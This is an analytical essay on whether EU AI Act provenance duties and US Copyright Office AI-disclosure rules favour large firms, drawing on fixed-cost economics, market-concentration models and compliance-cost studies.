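# Do provenance and compliance rules for AI outputs favor large incumbents?

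## The rules, and what it would mean for them to favor large firms

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from, including whether AI made or altered it. Governments and registries increasingly ask for this information from people who build AI systems, publish their output or claim rights in it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains some of the most detailed rules. Its marking and labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Critics argue that such rules protect large, established companies, because a small company must do much of the same work with far less money.

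A five-person start-up that sells an image generator in the EU under its own name and a large platform that offers one there must both mark every image so that software can recognize it as AI-made. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to a company that offers an image generator in the EU under its own name, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the product. The company's size is not part of the test. The Act requires only what is technically feasible, but the Commission calls feasibility "an objective notion" that does not vary with what a particular provider can afford. Cost can count in a provider's favor, but in the cases that the Commission describes, this depends on how little the output could deceive anyone (as with a car's navigation system), not on how many people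 the firm employs.

The two companies start from different positions. Google announced in July 2026 that it would sign the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling. The announcement, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026), cites SynthID, a watermark Google had already developed. A five-person company is unlikely to have its own. It may rely on marks added by the maker of an underlying model or by an outside service, but it remains responsible for whether those marks meet the legal standard.

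The complaint that the rules favor large firms predates the duties themselves. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, an analysis by the US State Department leaked. *EU AI Act Could Limit Competition* (2023), a note on the leak by the law firm Akin, reported the US concern that entrenched companies could absorb the cost of compliance and smaller entrants could not. ACT (2026), a trade group for small software developers and so an interested party, says its members consider the Act's rules on high-risk systems disproportionate for small companies. High-risk systems are AI systems in uses that the law lists as dangerous to safety or rights. ACT also points out that a later deadline does not reduce the cost of compliance.

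According to the European Commission, the transparency duties exist to reduce impersonation, deception, fraud and manipulation at scale, and to protect trust in what people see and read. Evidence that small firms pay more to comply is therefore not enough on its own to decide whether the rules are worth having.

### Four kinds of rule

Marking means putting a machine-readable sign into AI output, such as signed metadata or a watermark like SynthID. The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A company that retrains someone else's image generator and offers it under its own brand also becomes a provider. A platform does not become one by hosting pictures other people made, so a fair comparison is between a start-up's generator and the platform's own generator, excluding the billions of images on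 the platform's pages.

Labelling means telling the audience, by icon, text or sound, that AI made or altered the content. This duty falls on the deployer, which is whoever uses an AI system in a professional activity, such as a publisher or an advertising agency. In one of the European Commission's examples, a company outside the EU generates a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement shown inside the EU, and must label the advertisement. A client that orders a campaign from an agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer, so it has no duty to label. The watermark inside the file does not satisfy the duty, because the audience must be able to perceive the label without special tools, as the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. The EU offers a free label icon in three variants.

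The rule that people must know when they are talking to a chatbot is similar to labelling, but it applies to an interaction rather than a piece of content. The provider has to build the notice into the system.

Documentation means keeping written records of how a system works and how its maker controls the risks. The AI Act places the heaviest documentation duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These providers will need technical documentation and a quality management system, which can cost far more than a watermark.

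Registration means entering a system or a work in an official register. The EU is building a database of AI systems, including some that are exempt from the high-risk rules. A provider that concludes its recruitment tool poses no significant risk must still document that assessment and register the tool. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this duty but removed two items from the form. The US Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material in the works they register, so authors and publishers bear that burden for each work.

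A fixed compliance cost does not grow with how much a firm produces. For example, someone at the start-up has to read the Commission's fifty-page guidelines, which takes as long for a firm that sells a thousand images as for one that sells a billion. A variable compliance cost grows with each work, user or unit of data, as when a publisher checks and labels videos one at a time. Most duties impose both kinds of cost. The argument that rules favor large firms depends mainly on the fixed costs, because only fixed costs fall per image as the number of images rises.

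One firm can have several of these duties. A company that builds its own generator and uses it to produce deepfakes must meet both the provider's duty to mark them and the deployer's duty to label them.

### Where the EU rules stand in December 2026

The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the Digital Omnibus into account.

| Applies from | Duty | Who bears it |
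|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or other AI system | Providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Labelling deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest | Deployers |
| 2 August 2026 | Marking output, for systems new to the market from that date | Providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking output, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Providers |
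| 2 December 2027 (postponed) | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Mainly providers |
| 2 August 2028 (postponed) | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products, such as toys and lifts | Mainly providers |

The grace period for marking has only just ended, as Jarovsky (2026) noted that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. They conceded that those delays had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

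An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. In this debate the word usually means a large one, but under the timetable, being established is a separate advantage from being large. A provider whose image generator was on sale in July 2026 had four extra months to add its marks, while a rival that launched on 3 August had none. Legislators allowed the extra time so that existing providers could adapt without disrupting the market. The high-risk rules give existing products a longer-lasting advantage. A type of system lawfully on the market before the rules begin can generally stay there, and its maker can keep selling new units, without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Because both provisions depend on when a product was launched, they help a five-person firm with an old product but not a giant with a new one. Still, the firm with the most products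 on the market on the relevant date has the most to gain, and that will often be a large company.

### Three claims that people run together

Saying that a rule favors large firms can mean that small firms pay more for it relative to their revenue, that small firms leave the market or never enter it, or that large firms gain market share. These effects don't necessarily follow from one another, but they seem to, so people who make the argument tend to move from one to the next. The State Department's worry, as Akin reports it, contains a good deal of all three.

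In a hypothetical example, a marking rule costs every provider €50,000 a year. That is 5 percent of revenue for a start-up with revenue of €1 million, and 0.0005 percent for a company with revenue of €10 billion, a share ten thousand times smaller. But if the start-up was making €200,000 a year in profit, it now makes €150,000 and stays in business. If it also keeps its prices and customers, market shares stay the same despite the unequal burden.

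The other claims can also be true independently of one another. Small firms may close without large firms gaining share, because their customers switch to a medium-sized rival or stop buying. Large firms may gain share while every small firm survives, if buyers come to think a well-known name is the safer choice under a new law.

#### Do small firms pay more relative to revenue?

Showing this requires data on compliance spending as a share of revenue for firms of different sizes, and a way to separate what the rule costs from what firms would have spent anyway. Researchers have studied this question for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an older American law that tightened financial reporting and auditing for publicly listed companies. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that larger companies paid more in total but that the burden was heavier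 for smaller ones.

According to Fox News, an earlier GAO report put median audit fees at $1.14 per $100 of revenue for companies with a stock-market value of $75 million or less and at 13 cents for those worth over $1 billion, a ratio of almost nine to one. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports the figures for the classes in between, which fall steadily from 56 cents to 25, so the pattern does not depend on a few tiny companies at the bottom. However, these are total audit fees. Small companies would probably have paid more per dollar of revenue than large ones even without the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the law cannot account for the whole ratio. GAO also warns in its later study that compliance costs are hard to isolate from a company's broader costs.

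#### Do small firms leave, or never enter?

Here the relevant data are the number of small firms selling in the market before and after the rule, the number that close or withdraw a product, and the number of new ones that appear. Deterred entry is harder to measure because a company that was never founded leaves no record. Researchers have to infer it from a fall in launches or early investment.

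What a firm is leaving also matters. RAND researchers concluded, according to Fox News, that the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley had led more small public companies to return to private ownership. Those companies left the stock exchange, where the law applied, but could keep selling to the same customers. In an earlier report, GAO found that small companies bore disproportionate audit costs, but it called the law's effect on their ability to raise money unclear. An AI start-up can similarly close its service to users in the EU and carry on elsewhere, which would count as exit in European data but not in American data.

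The EU's voluntary code offers only limited early evidence on this point. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has one section on marking for providers and another on labelling for deployers, and firms that sign have a simpler way to show that they comply. By 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories, 103 of them for the section on marking. The list includes Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, as well as Google, Meta and Microsoft. About half of the roughly 190 organizations that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies, which the Commission takes as a sign that the code helps firms of all sizes. The signatures do show that many small firms expect to stay in the market, but the list leaves out companies that gave up, and nobody can work out what proportion of small providers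 signed without knowing how many there were to begin with.

#### Do large firms gain market share?

For this one needs each firm's share of sales, or of use where the product is free, before and after the rule. Economists often summarize the shares in a measure of market concentration, meaning how far sales or use are gathered in a few firms. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, the sum of the squared market shares:

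HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's market share in percent, s₂ is the second's, and so on through all n firms. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest firm closes and all its customers go to the largest, the index rises to 3,800.

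Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so the HHI may barely change even if many start-ups close. If a start-up with 0.1 percent of the market closes and the firm with 40 percent takes all its customers, the index rises by only 8 points out of 10,000. The index can also rise when the market leader gains nothing. If the customers of the 10 percent firm in the example go to the 20 percent firm instead, the index rises to 3,400 while the leader stays at 40 percent. A study therefore has to report the largest firms' shares as well as the HHI to show that those firms gained.

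### Separating the rule from everything else

All these measures change for reasons unrelated to regulation. AI companies fail because a competitor releases a better model, and market leaders grow because they have more computing power. Simply comparing the measures before and after a rule takes effect would attribute all of the change to the rule.

The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, in which researchers compare the change in a group the rule covers with the change over the same period in a similar group it does not cover.

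Estimated effect = (covered group after − covered group before) − (uncovered group after − uncovered group before)

If the number of small image-generation firms falls by 15 percent where the rule applies and by 5 percent where it does not, the rule's estimated effect is a fall of 10 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the rule. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the groups changed at similar rates in earlier years.

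The AI Act makes a clean comparison group hard to find. It covers providers anywhere in the world that sell in the EU, and can cover them even when only their output is used there. An American start-up with European customers is therefore covered, and a company that ships one version of its product everywhere may mark images for American users because it must mark them for European ones. Firms have also known since 2024 that the duties were coming, so some will have spent money on compliance or changed their plans before any official start date. The marking duty has applied to established systems for only a few days, and the main high-risk duties have not begun. For measured effects on small and large firms, one has to look to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law with a similar reach that has governed the handling of personal data since May 2018.

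## How a fixed compliance cost changes a market

The expectation that a law like the GDPR will help large firms starts from simple arithmetic. A firm's average cost, meaning its cost per unit sold, is

AC = c + F/q

where c is the cost of producing one more unit, F is the fixed cost and q is the number of units. The more the firm sells, the closer F/q gets to zero.

Suppose again that a marking rule costs every provider €50,000 a year, and that two companies sell AI-generated images at 10 cents each. The small one sells 5 million images, so the rule adds 1 cent to the cost of each, or 10 percent of its €500,000 revenue. The large one sells 50 billion, so the rule adds a ten-thousandth of a cent to the cost of each, or 0.001 percent of its €5 billion revenue. If the small company was making less than a cent of profit per image, it now loses money at 10 cents, a price the large one has little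 reason to raise.

*The Adoption of AI and the Threat to Innovation* (Bentata and Bouzou, 2026), a Montreal think tank's note advising Canada against copying the AI Act, applies this reasoning to the high-risk rules. It cites an estimate from a study for the European Commission that a quality management system could cost up to €240,000 for a business with one employee and up to €401,000 for one with 100. The smaller business would pay about sixty times as much per employee. The cost looks mostly fixed, since it rises by only two-thirds for a workforce a hundred times larger. Bentata and Bouzou call it "a real barrier to entry", but a heavier burden on smaller businesses does not establish that on its own.

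### How many firms a market can hold

Sun (2016), in *Oligopoly*, a set of lecture notes, works through the textbook model of entry. Identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to sell. The price falls as their total output rises:

P = a − bQ

Here Q is total output, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how much the price falls with each extra unit. (Sun sets b to 1.) Each firm has a unit cost of c and a fixed cost of F.

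A firm that sells one more unit earns P − c on it, but also pushes the price down by b on the q units it was already selling. It therefore expands until P − c = bq. With n identical firms, Q = nq, and solving for q gives

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

Each firm earns its margin, bq, on q units and then pays the fixed cost:

Profit = (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²) − F

New firms enter as long as this is above zero, so entry stops at

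n = (a − c) / √(bF) − 1

The fixed cost F appears in the profit equation but not in the equation for output, so a firm that stays in the market has no reason to change its output or price merely because F rises. F affects the market only through firms' decisions about whether to be in it.

In this example, a − c = 100 and b = 1. If the formula gives a fractional number of firms, we round down, because one more firm would make a loss.

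| Fixed cost F | Firms | Output per firm | Total output | Price minus unit cost | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 6 | 14.3 | 85.7 | 14.3 | 1,667 |
| 400 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10,000 |

Raising the fixed cost F from 100 to 400 cuts the market from nine firms to four and more than doubles the HHI. Buyers get less and pay more. Each of the four remaining firms sells twice as much as before but makes no more profit, because the higher margin only just covers the higher fixed cost. The HHI can therefore rise sharply without any firm in the market being better off.

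These changes are big because the assumed compliance cost is very large. F includes all of a firm's fixed costs, so going from 100 to 400 means that compliance costs three times as much as all the other fixed costs combined. Smaller increases may close one firm or none. The market holds eight firms whether F is 101 or 123, so firms would pay for a rule that raised F from 101 to 123 entirely out of profits.

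The direction of the effect does not depend on the straight-line demand curve. In *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium*, Corchón and Fradera proved for a much wider class of markets that a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms or their total output, and never reduces output per firm. They too assume identical firms that choose quantities. Sun notes that if firms with identical products and costs compete on price instead, they undercut each other until none can recover a fixed cost, and only one firm remains. A compliance cost can then reduce the number of firms only by closing the market. It is reasonable to assume that firms choose quantities where they must build capacity before they sell, because price competition can then lead to the same result as quantity competition. This may be true of image generators, which need computing power.

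Having fewer firms doesn't always hurt society. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, showed that markets for identical products tend to attract too many firms, because part of an entrant's earnings comes from business taken from other firms. By Sun's formula for the best number of firms, the nine-firm market above should have three or four. But the rule cuts the number to four by raising each firm's fixed cost from 100 to 400, which raises total fixed costs from 900 to 1,600. The gain to buyers, measured as what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, falls from 4,050 to 3,200. Any benefit from the rule itself, such as less deception, would have to make up that difference.

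### When firms differ in size

The model's most serious omission is differences in firm size, so it cannot show a large firm gaining at the expense of small ones. In a variation that can, b stays at 1 and a is 100, but one large firm has a unit cost of zero while every other firm has a unit cost of 20. All of them pay the same fixed cost, which a new rule raises from 100 to 225.

| | Before the rule (F = 100) | After the rule (F = 225) |
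|---|---|---|
| Small firms in the market | 4 | 2 |
| Price | 30 | 35 |
| Output of the large firm | 30 | 35 |
| Output of each small firm | 10 | 15 |
| Large firm's market share | 43% | 54% |
| Large firm's profit | 800 | 1,000 |
| HHI | 2,653 | 3,964 |

Two small firms leave, and the other two break even, as they did before. The large firm pays 125 more in fixed costs but is still 200 better off.

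The variation still leaves out much that matters for AI products. Image generators differ in style and quality, so a small one may keep loyal customers even if a rival could charge less. Some companies give the product away to sell something else. Small firms can also grow, so a rule that closes a young start-up removes a competitor that might later have become large.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can gain from a cost it also has to pay, a possibility economists call raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the theory for a dominant firm surrounded by many small competitors. One of its examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. The paper contrasts this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to ruin a competitor in the hope of recovering the money later.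 A costly rule can profit the dominant firm immediately, even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs cut their output and the dominant firm can then raise its price or its market share.

The condition for a gain concerns the dominant firm's residual demand, meaning the demand left over once the small firms have sold their output. As the small firms retreat, the dominant firm can sell its original quantity at a higher price. It is certain to profit if that price rises by more than its own average cost. With straight-line supply and demand, the price rise is

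m × s / (s + d)

where m is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, s is how much more they supply for each extra cent on the price, and d is how much less buyers want.

Suppose a labelling rule adds 4 cents to small firms' cost per image. For each 1-cent rise in price, these firms supply 3 million more images and buyers want 1 million fewer. The dominant firm can then charge 4 × 3/(3 + 1) = 3 cents more without selling fewer images. If the rule raises the dominant firm's average cost by 1 cent, it gains 2 cents per image. If buyers instead want 9 million fewer images for each extra cent, the price rises by only 1 cent and the gain disappears. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), a later and more general treatment, concludes that the price is more likely to rise by more than the dominant firm's average cost when higher costs make small firms cut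 output sharply, when the dominant firm's average cost hardly changes, and when neither buyers nor small firms respond much to price.

The price rise depends on m, however, and a purely fixed compliance cost leaves m at zero. As long as every firm stays in the market, the price does not rise, so the dominant firm pays its share of the cost and is worse off. If the rule in the example above had raised F from 80 to 95, all four small firms would have stayed and the large firm would have lost 15.

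Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, analyzed the fixed-cost case, in which firms gain only by driving out a rival or keeping one from entering. In the earlier market of identical firms, each firm earns 100 before fixed costs when there are nine firms and 123 when there are eight. If F is 90, each of the nine makes a profit of 10. If F rises to slightly more than 100, one firm must leave, and the remaining eight make about 23 each, more than double their earlier profit, even though their own fixed costs rose by about 10. Hviid and Olczak prove that an increase just large enough to exclude one firm raises the survivors' profits in every model of this quantity-setting type, and in many others.

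Each firm gains only if a rival leaves the market and it stays. A large firm with low unit costs can be fairly confident of staying. But Hviid and Olczak show that the firm that gains may be less efficient than the rival it excludes. They consider the case where its advantage is that it commits to its output first, so the rule protects it for having moved early.

*Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1985) made a similar argument about American workplace-safety and environmental rules. It argued that the competitive advantage to a regulated firm can outweigh what the firm spends on compliance, because such rules affect some firms much more than others. A firm can gain this way without having lobbied for the rule, or even after opposing it.

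### When the argument fails

The argument does not apply to variable costs. If a publisher must pay someone €2 to check and label each video, the cost per video is the same for small and large publishers, so size itself gives no advantage. Such a cost can still reduce the number of firms. In the first model, with F at 100, adding 10 to every firm's unit cost reduces the number from nine to eight, because the higher price leaves less business to share. Large publishers regain their advantage if they can replace the person with software, which turns the variable cost into a fixed one that only they can spread over enough videos.

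The argument also weakens when compliance is a small part of the cost of entry. For a developer that spends €50 million training a model, a rule that costs €50,000 to comply with raises fixed costs by 0.1 percent. The entry formula then implies that n + 1 falls by about 0.05 percent, so in practice no firm leaves unless it was already barely breaking even. But many AI companies don't train a model. The OECD notes that access to other companies' models, or to open-source tools, may reduce fixed costs and the size a firm needs to compete. Suppose a start-up builds on a rented model and needs only €100,000 to launch. The same rule raises its fixed costs by half, and a market that held nine such firms now holds seven. A given compliance cost therefore matters more as AI makes it cheaper to start a company. Firms that build on another company's model are the most exposed, though they may be able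 to rely on that company's marks.

A small firm may also be able to buy compliance from a supplier that charges by the image and spreads the fixed cost over all its customers. The models above include only the cost of compliance, not any benefit to the firm. If buyers took a label as a sign of quality, a small firm without a famous name might benefit more from it than a large one.

Finally, F may differ between firms. Legislators often exempt small firms or give them lighter duties, and regulators may inspect large firms more often. Either practice could cancel or reverse the advantage of size. Whether that happens depends on how governments write and enforce their rules, and there is evidence on this from the American economy as a whole.

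### Compliance work in American firms

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured the share of firms' wage bills spent on obeying rules. They identified 829 tasks related to regulation among the 19,636 in a US database of occupations, and used them to estimate how much of each occupation's work is regulatory. Compliance officers have the highest share, at 34.3 percent. The researchers then applied these percentages to government survey data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014.

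If a firm pays €10 million in wages, including €500,000 to compliance officers, and nobody else there does regulatory work, the researchers' index counts €171,500 of those wages as compliance spending. That gives the firm a score of 1.7 percent. The average American firm scored 1.34 percent, or 3.33 percent on a broader definition that includes tax work. As one would expect, the index rose among credit card issuers after Congress restricted their fees in 2009, and fell in oil and gas extraction after a 2005 law exempted the industry from some environmental rules.

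Trebbi and colleagues found that firms with about 500 employees spent the largest share of their wages on compliance. That share was about 47 percent greater than the smallest firms' share and 18 percent greater than the largest firms'. The largest firms' share was therefore roughly a quarter greater than the smallest firms'. If compliance were mainly a fixed cost that applied equally to every firm, the smallest firms would have spent the largest share. The spending pattern held when the researchers compared firms within the same industry and state, and when they added the cost of equipment. It was weaker in some sectors, including manufacturing and utilities.

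The fall above 500 employees fits the fixed-cost argument. Larger firms hand compliance to specialists, whose share of the work almost triples between firms of 50 and firms of 5,000. To explain the rise below 500, Trebbi and colleagues considered whether the law requires less of small firms or whether small firms comply less because inspectors rarely visit. They sorted compliance tasks by whether they responded to new rules, measured by federal agencies' own estimates of the hours the rules would take, or to enforcement, measured by the number of regulatory staff at each agency. The index differed by 0.57 percentage points between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees, and tasks that responded to the rules accounted for 0.55 of that. The researchers found no sign that enforcement played a sizable part.

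This is a real problem for the claim that regulation in general weighs most on the smallest firms, but the measure has gaps, several of them in costs a start-up would face. It covers existing firms, so it misses anyone the rules deterred from starting one. It does not separately capture the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which Trebbi and colleagues accept may be a substantial barrier. It also excludes payments to outside lawyers and accountants. The researchers cite surveys that put spending on outside advisers at 3 to 9 percent of compliance costs in finance and manufacturing, but a company of five is less likely than a bank to have a lawyer on staff. The audit fees that weighed heavily on small listed companies under Sarbanes-Oxley were payments of this kind.

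Wage data can also miss compliance work in very small firms, where people with unrelated job titles may do it. Trebbi and colleagues checked for this in 14 million job advertisements and found that, for the same occupation, medium-sized firms asked for the most regulatory skills. This eases the concern about employees, but a founder who spends a week reading the Commission's guidelines probably shows up in neither the wage data nor the advertisements. Other measures have also given different results. A 1995 report by Hopkins for the US Small Business Administration, which Trebbi and colleagues mention, found that paperwork and tax compliance took about twice as large a share of turnover in the smallest firms as in the largest.

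How far the American pattern applies to AI rules depends mainly on exemptions. The evidence suggests that small American firms have light burdens largely because lawmakers exempted them from many requirements. The EU's duty to mark AI output has no exemption based on size, so a five-person provider is closer to the textbook model, in which every firm pays the same fixed cost.

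## Registering AI-assisted works with the US Copyright Office

Applicants of every size must disclose AI-generated material to the US Copyright Office. Much of the cost recurs with each work, which would normally give a large firm no advantage. But the Office's cheapest registration options serve individual authors and photographers, and AI-assisted works appear not to qualify for them.

### Why authors register

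In the United States, copyright exists from the moment someone writes a story down or takes a photograph, and registration is voluntary. But the owner of a US work cannot sue for infringement in federal court until the US Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed that filing an application is not enough. If a work is registered within five years of publication, courts also presume that the copyright is valid and the facts on the certificate are true, according to the Office's *Proposed Schedule and Analysis of Copyright Fees to Go into Effect* (2026).

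A copyright owner who registers early enough can seek attorney's fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of what the owner lost. Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful. To qualify for these remedies, the owner of a published work generally must register it before the infringement begins or within three months of publication.

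Suppose a website copies a freelancer's photograph that would have cost $200 to license. If she registered late, she might recover a few hundred dollars and have to pay her own lawyer, so suing makes little sense. If she registered early, the website has a good reason to settle. A large publisher can occasionally afford a lawsuit that costs more than it brings in, but a freelancer usually can't, so early registration probably matters more to her.

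### What an applicant has to do

In guidance that took effect on 16 March 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) told applicants registering AI-assisted works to disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. The Office regards this as an extension of an existing duty, because applicants already had to exclude anything previously published, previously registered, in the public domain or owned by someone else.

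The applicant first decides whether the AI material is more than de minimis (too slight to matter). The test is whether the material would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. U.S. Copyright Office officials worked through invented examples in a June 2023 webinar, transcribed in *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023).

| Work | What the AI did | Disclose? |
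|---|---|---|
| Novel | Suggested names, plot points and dialogue that the author left out of the final text | No |
| Children's book in rhyme | Wrote two rhyming lines on six or seven occasions | Yes |
| Textbook | Checked spelling, numbered pages and made the table of contents | No |
| Reality TV episode | Blurred faces and license plates | No |
| Film remake | Recreated the New York skyline and made some special effects | Yes |
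| Picture of a car and a deer in a forest | Generated the forest | Yes |
| The same picture, all of it made by a person | Sharpened the image or changed the background color | No |

Many real cases are less clear. For example, a photographer might use AI to extend a plain background by a few inches, which is a bigger change than altering a color but a smaller one than generating a forest. When an audience member asked for a firm threshold, the officials said they could not give one in words, pixels or musical notes.

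If the applicant must disclose the AI material, she describes the human contribution in a field called "Author Created". This might be the text of a book, or the selection and arrangement of its pictures. She should not name the AI tool or its maker as an author. On the "Limitation of Claim" screen, she excludes the AI material with a phrase such as "artwork generated by AI" and identifies the new material she is claiming. She still submits the complete work, including the excluded parts.

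An examiner reviews the application and may write to the applicant for more information. An applicant who doesn't know how to fill in the form can state that the work contains AI-generated material and wait for the Office to contact her.

Officials stressed that applicants don't have to supply a spreadsheet of every use of AI. "A simple statement in the application will suffice," one said during the webinar. That is enough for both a picture book with one AI-generated drawing and a film with hundreds of AI-generated shots. This is strong evidence against the claim that disclosure is a heavy burden, at least for the form itself.

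The officials added that disclosure only occasionally led them to refuse a work. But by then the Office had received fewer than 100 claims that it knew involved generative AI, compared with more than 500,000 total applications each year. Most of the AI claims had been straightforward, so the webinar reveals little about how examiners treat hard ones.

### When an application is wrong

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book with human-written text and images from Midjourney, an AI image service. Its author's application did not mention AI, and the Office registered the whole work. After the author announced on social media that the Office had registered AI artwork, officials asked for more information. In February 2023, they decided to cancel the registration and issue a narrower one. The new registration covers the text and the way the author selected and arranged the text and images, but not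 the individual images.

Under guidance the Office issued a month later, the author could have initially received much the same registration by claiming the text and arrangement and excluding the images. The cancellation therefore removed only material that the Office considered unprotected by copyright. But it showed that the Office can narrow a registration after granting it because of something the owner posts online.

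The 2023 guidance asks applicants to correct earlier omissions. Anyone with a pending application should contact the Office, which adds a note for the examiner. Anyone who already has a registration should file a supplementary registration, which carries its own fee. If the owner doesn't do this, the Office may cancel a registration that lacks essential information. A court may also disregard the registration under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, but only if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the registration had it known the truth.

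The word "knowingly" protects applicants who make honest mistakes. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), a fabric designer had registered 31 designs in one application, some of which did not belong in the same filing. The Supreme Court held that an applicant can be excused for not knowing the law as well as the facts. Officials at the webinar took this to mean that a registration with an error can still support a lawsuit unless the applicant actually knew of it. For an AI-assisted work, a court would ask whether the applicant knew about the duty to disclose or was willfully blind to it.

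The officials were also more relaxed about old registrations than the written guidance suggests. They said the Office was not generally reopening them, and owners who had applied before 16 March 2023 could decide whether to file a correction. Filing one would mainly be worthwhile before a lawsuit.

In principle, *Unicolors* helps a freelancer more than a studio, because a company with a legal department will struggle to convince a judge that it didn't know the rule. But the protection applies only once someone has challenged the registration in court, and the freelancer then has to pay a lawyer to argue that she didn't know. It also weakens with time, since anyone who has disclosed AI material once can hardly plead ignorance later. Even a registration that survives the challenge gives its owner no claim over the AI-generated parts.

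### What counts as human authorship now

How much of an AI-assisted work an applicant must exclude from the claim depends on how much the law treats as human-authored. In its 2023 guidance, the Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. It reasoned that the user chooses the subject but the machine determines how it is carried out, so the result has no human author. The Office kept this view in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which followed more than 10,000 public comments, and concluded that prompts alone did not give users enough control over the output of the tools then available. People can still claim their own work where it remains visible in the output, and any creative changes or arrangement they add.

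The courts have so far settled the question only for works to which no human contributed. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that an AI system cannot be the author of such a work. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) notes. The law firm Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* points out that the appeals court did not decide how much a person must contribute to qualify as an author.

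*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case before a federal court in Colorado, may decide whether prompting an AI can amount to authorship. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he argues that his more than 600 prompts amount to authorship and that Midjourney is a tool like a camera. The Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be an author.

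In January, the U.S. Copyright Office asked the court to rule in its favor (*Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Allen was still waiting for a decision in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). If he wins, applicants will have less to exclude, and the disclosure rule will matter less.

The case also gives some idea of how long it takes to contest a refusal. According to the law firm McBrayer, Allen applied in September 2022, and the Office refused him that December. It turned down two requests for reconsideration in 2023, and he sued in September 2024. Almost four years after he applied, the dispute was still unresolved. A film studio could sustain a dispute that long over one valuable work, but few freelancers could.

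The authorship requirement may itself favor applicants with money. One of the webinar's examples is a writer who illustrates her book with AI-generated pictures. She can register the text but not the artwork, while a publisher that pays an illustrator can register both. The disclosure rule doesn't cause this difference, which would remain even if the Office abolished its disclosure form.

### The cost of filing works one at a time

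A less obvious cost comes from the form the 2023 guidance requires. Anyone who used AI in creating a work "must use the Standard Application", which covers one work and currently costs $65, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fees*. The simpler Single Application costs $45, but it is only for a single work by one author who also owns it and did not make it for hire.

A freelance illustrator who discloses AI material pays $65 to register a work instead of $45. Only individual authors pay this small extra amount, because a studio that owns its employees' work as work made for hire could never use the $45 form and pays $65 with or without AI.

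Photographers may lose far more. They can register up to 750 photographs in one group for $55, but they must use a separate application to do so. The instruction to use the Standard Application therefore appears to exclude AI-assisted photographs from such a group. The table below compares the fees for 500 images. The last column uses the proposed fees listed by APA, a photographers' association.

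| 500 images | Applications | Current fees | Proposed fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, as one group | 1 | $55 | $85 |
| Ordinary photographs, one at a time on the Single Application | 500 | $22,500 | $27,500 |
| AI-assisted photographs, one at a time on the Standard Application | 500 | $32,500 | $42,500 |

At current fees, the photographer pays 11 cents per image to register the group and $65 per image to register the AI-assisted works, almost 600 times as much. If each application takes 15 minutes, she also spends 125 hours on forms. The Office would lose money, since it estimates that the $65 fee covers about 47 percent of the cost of processing an electronic claim. Processing 500 claims would cost roughly $69,000.

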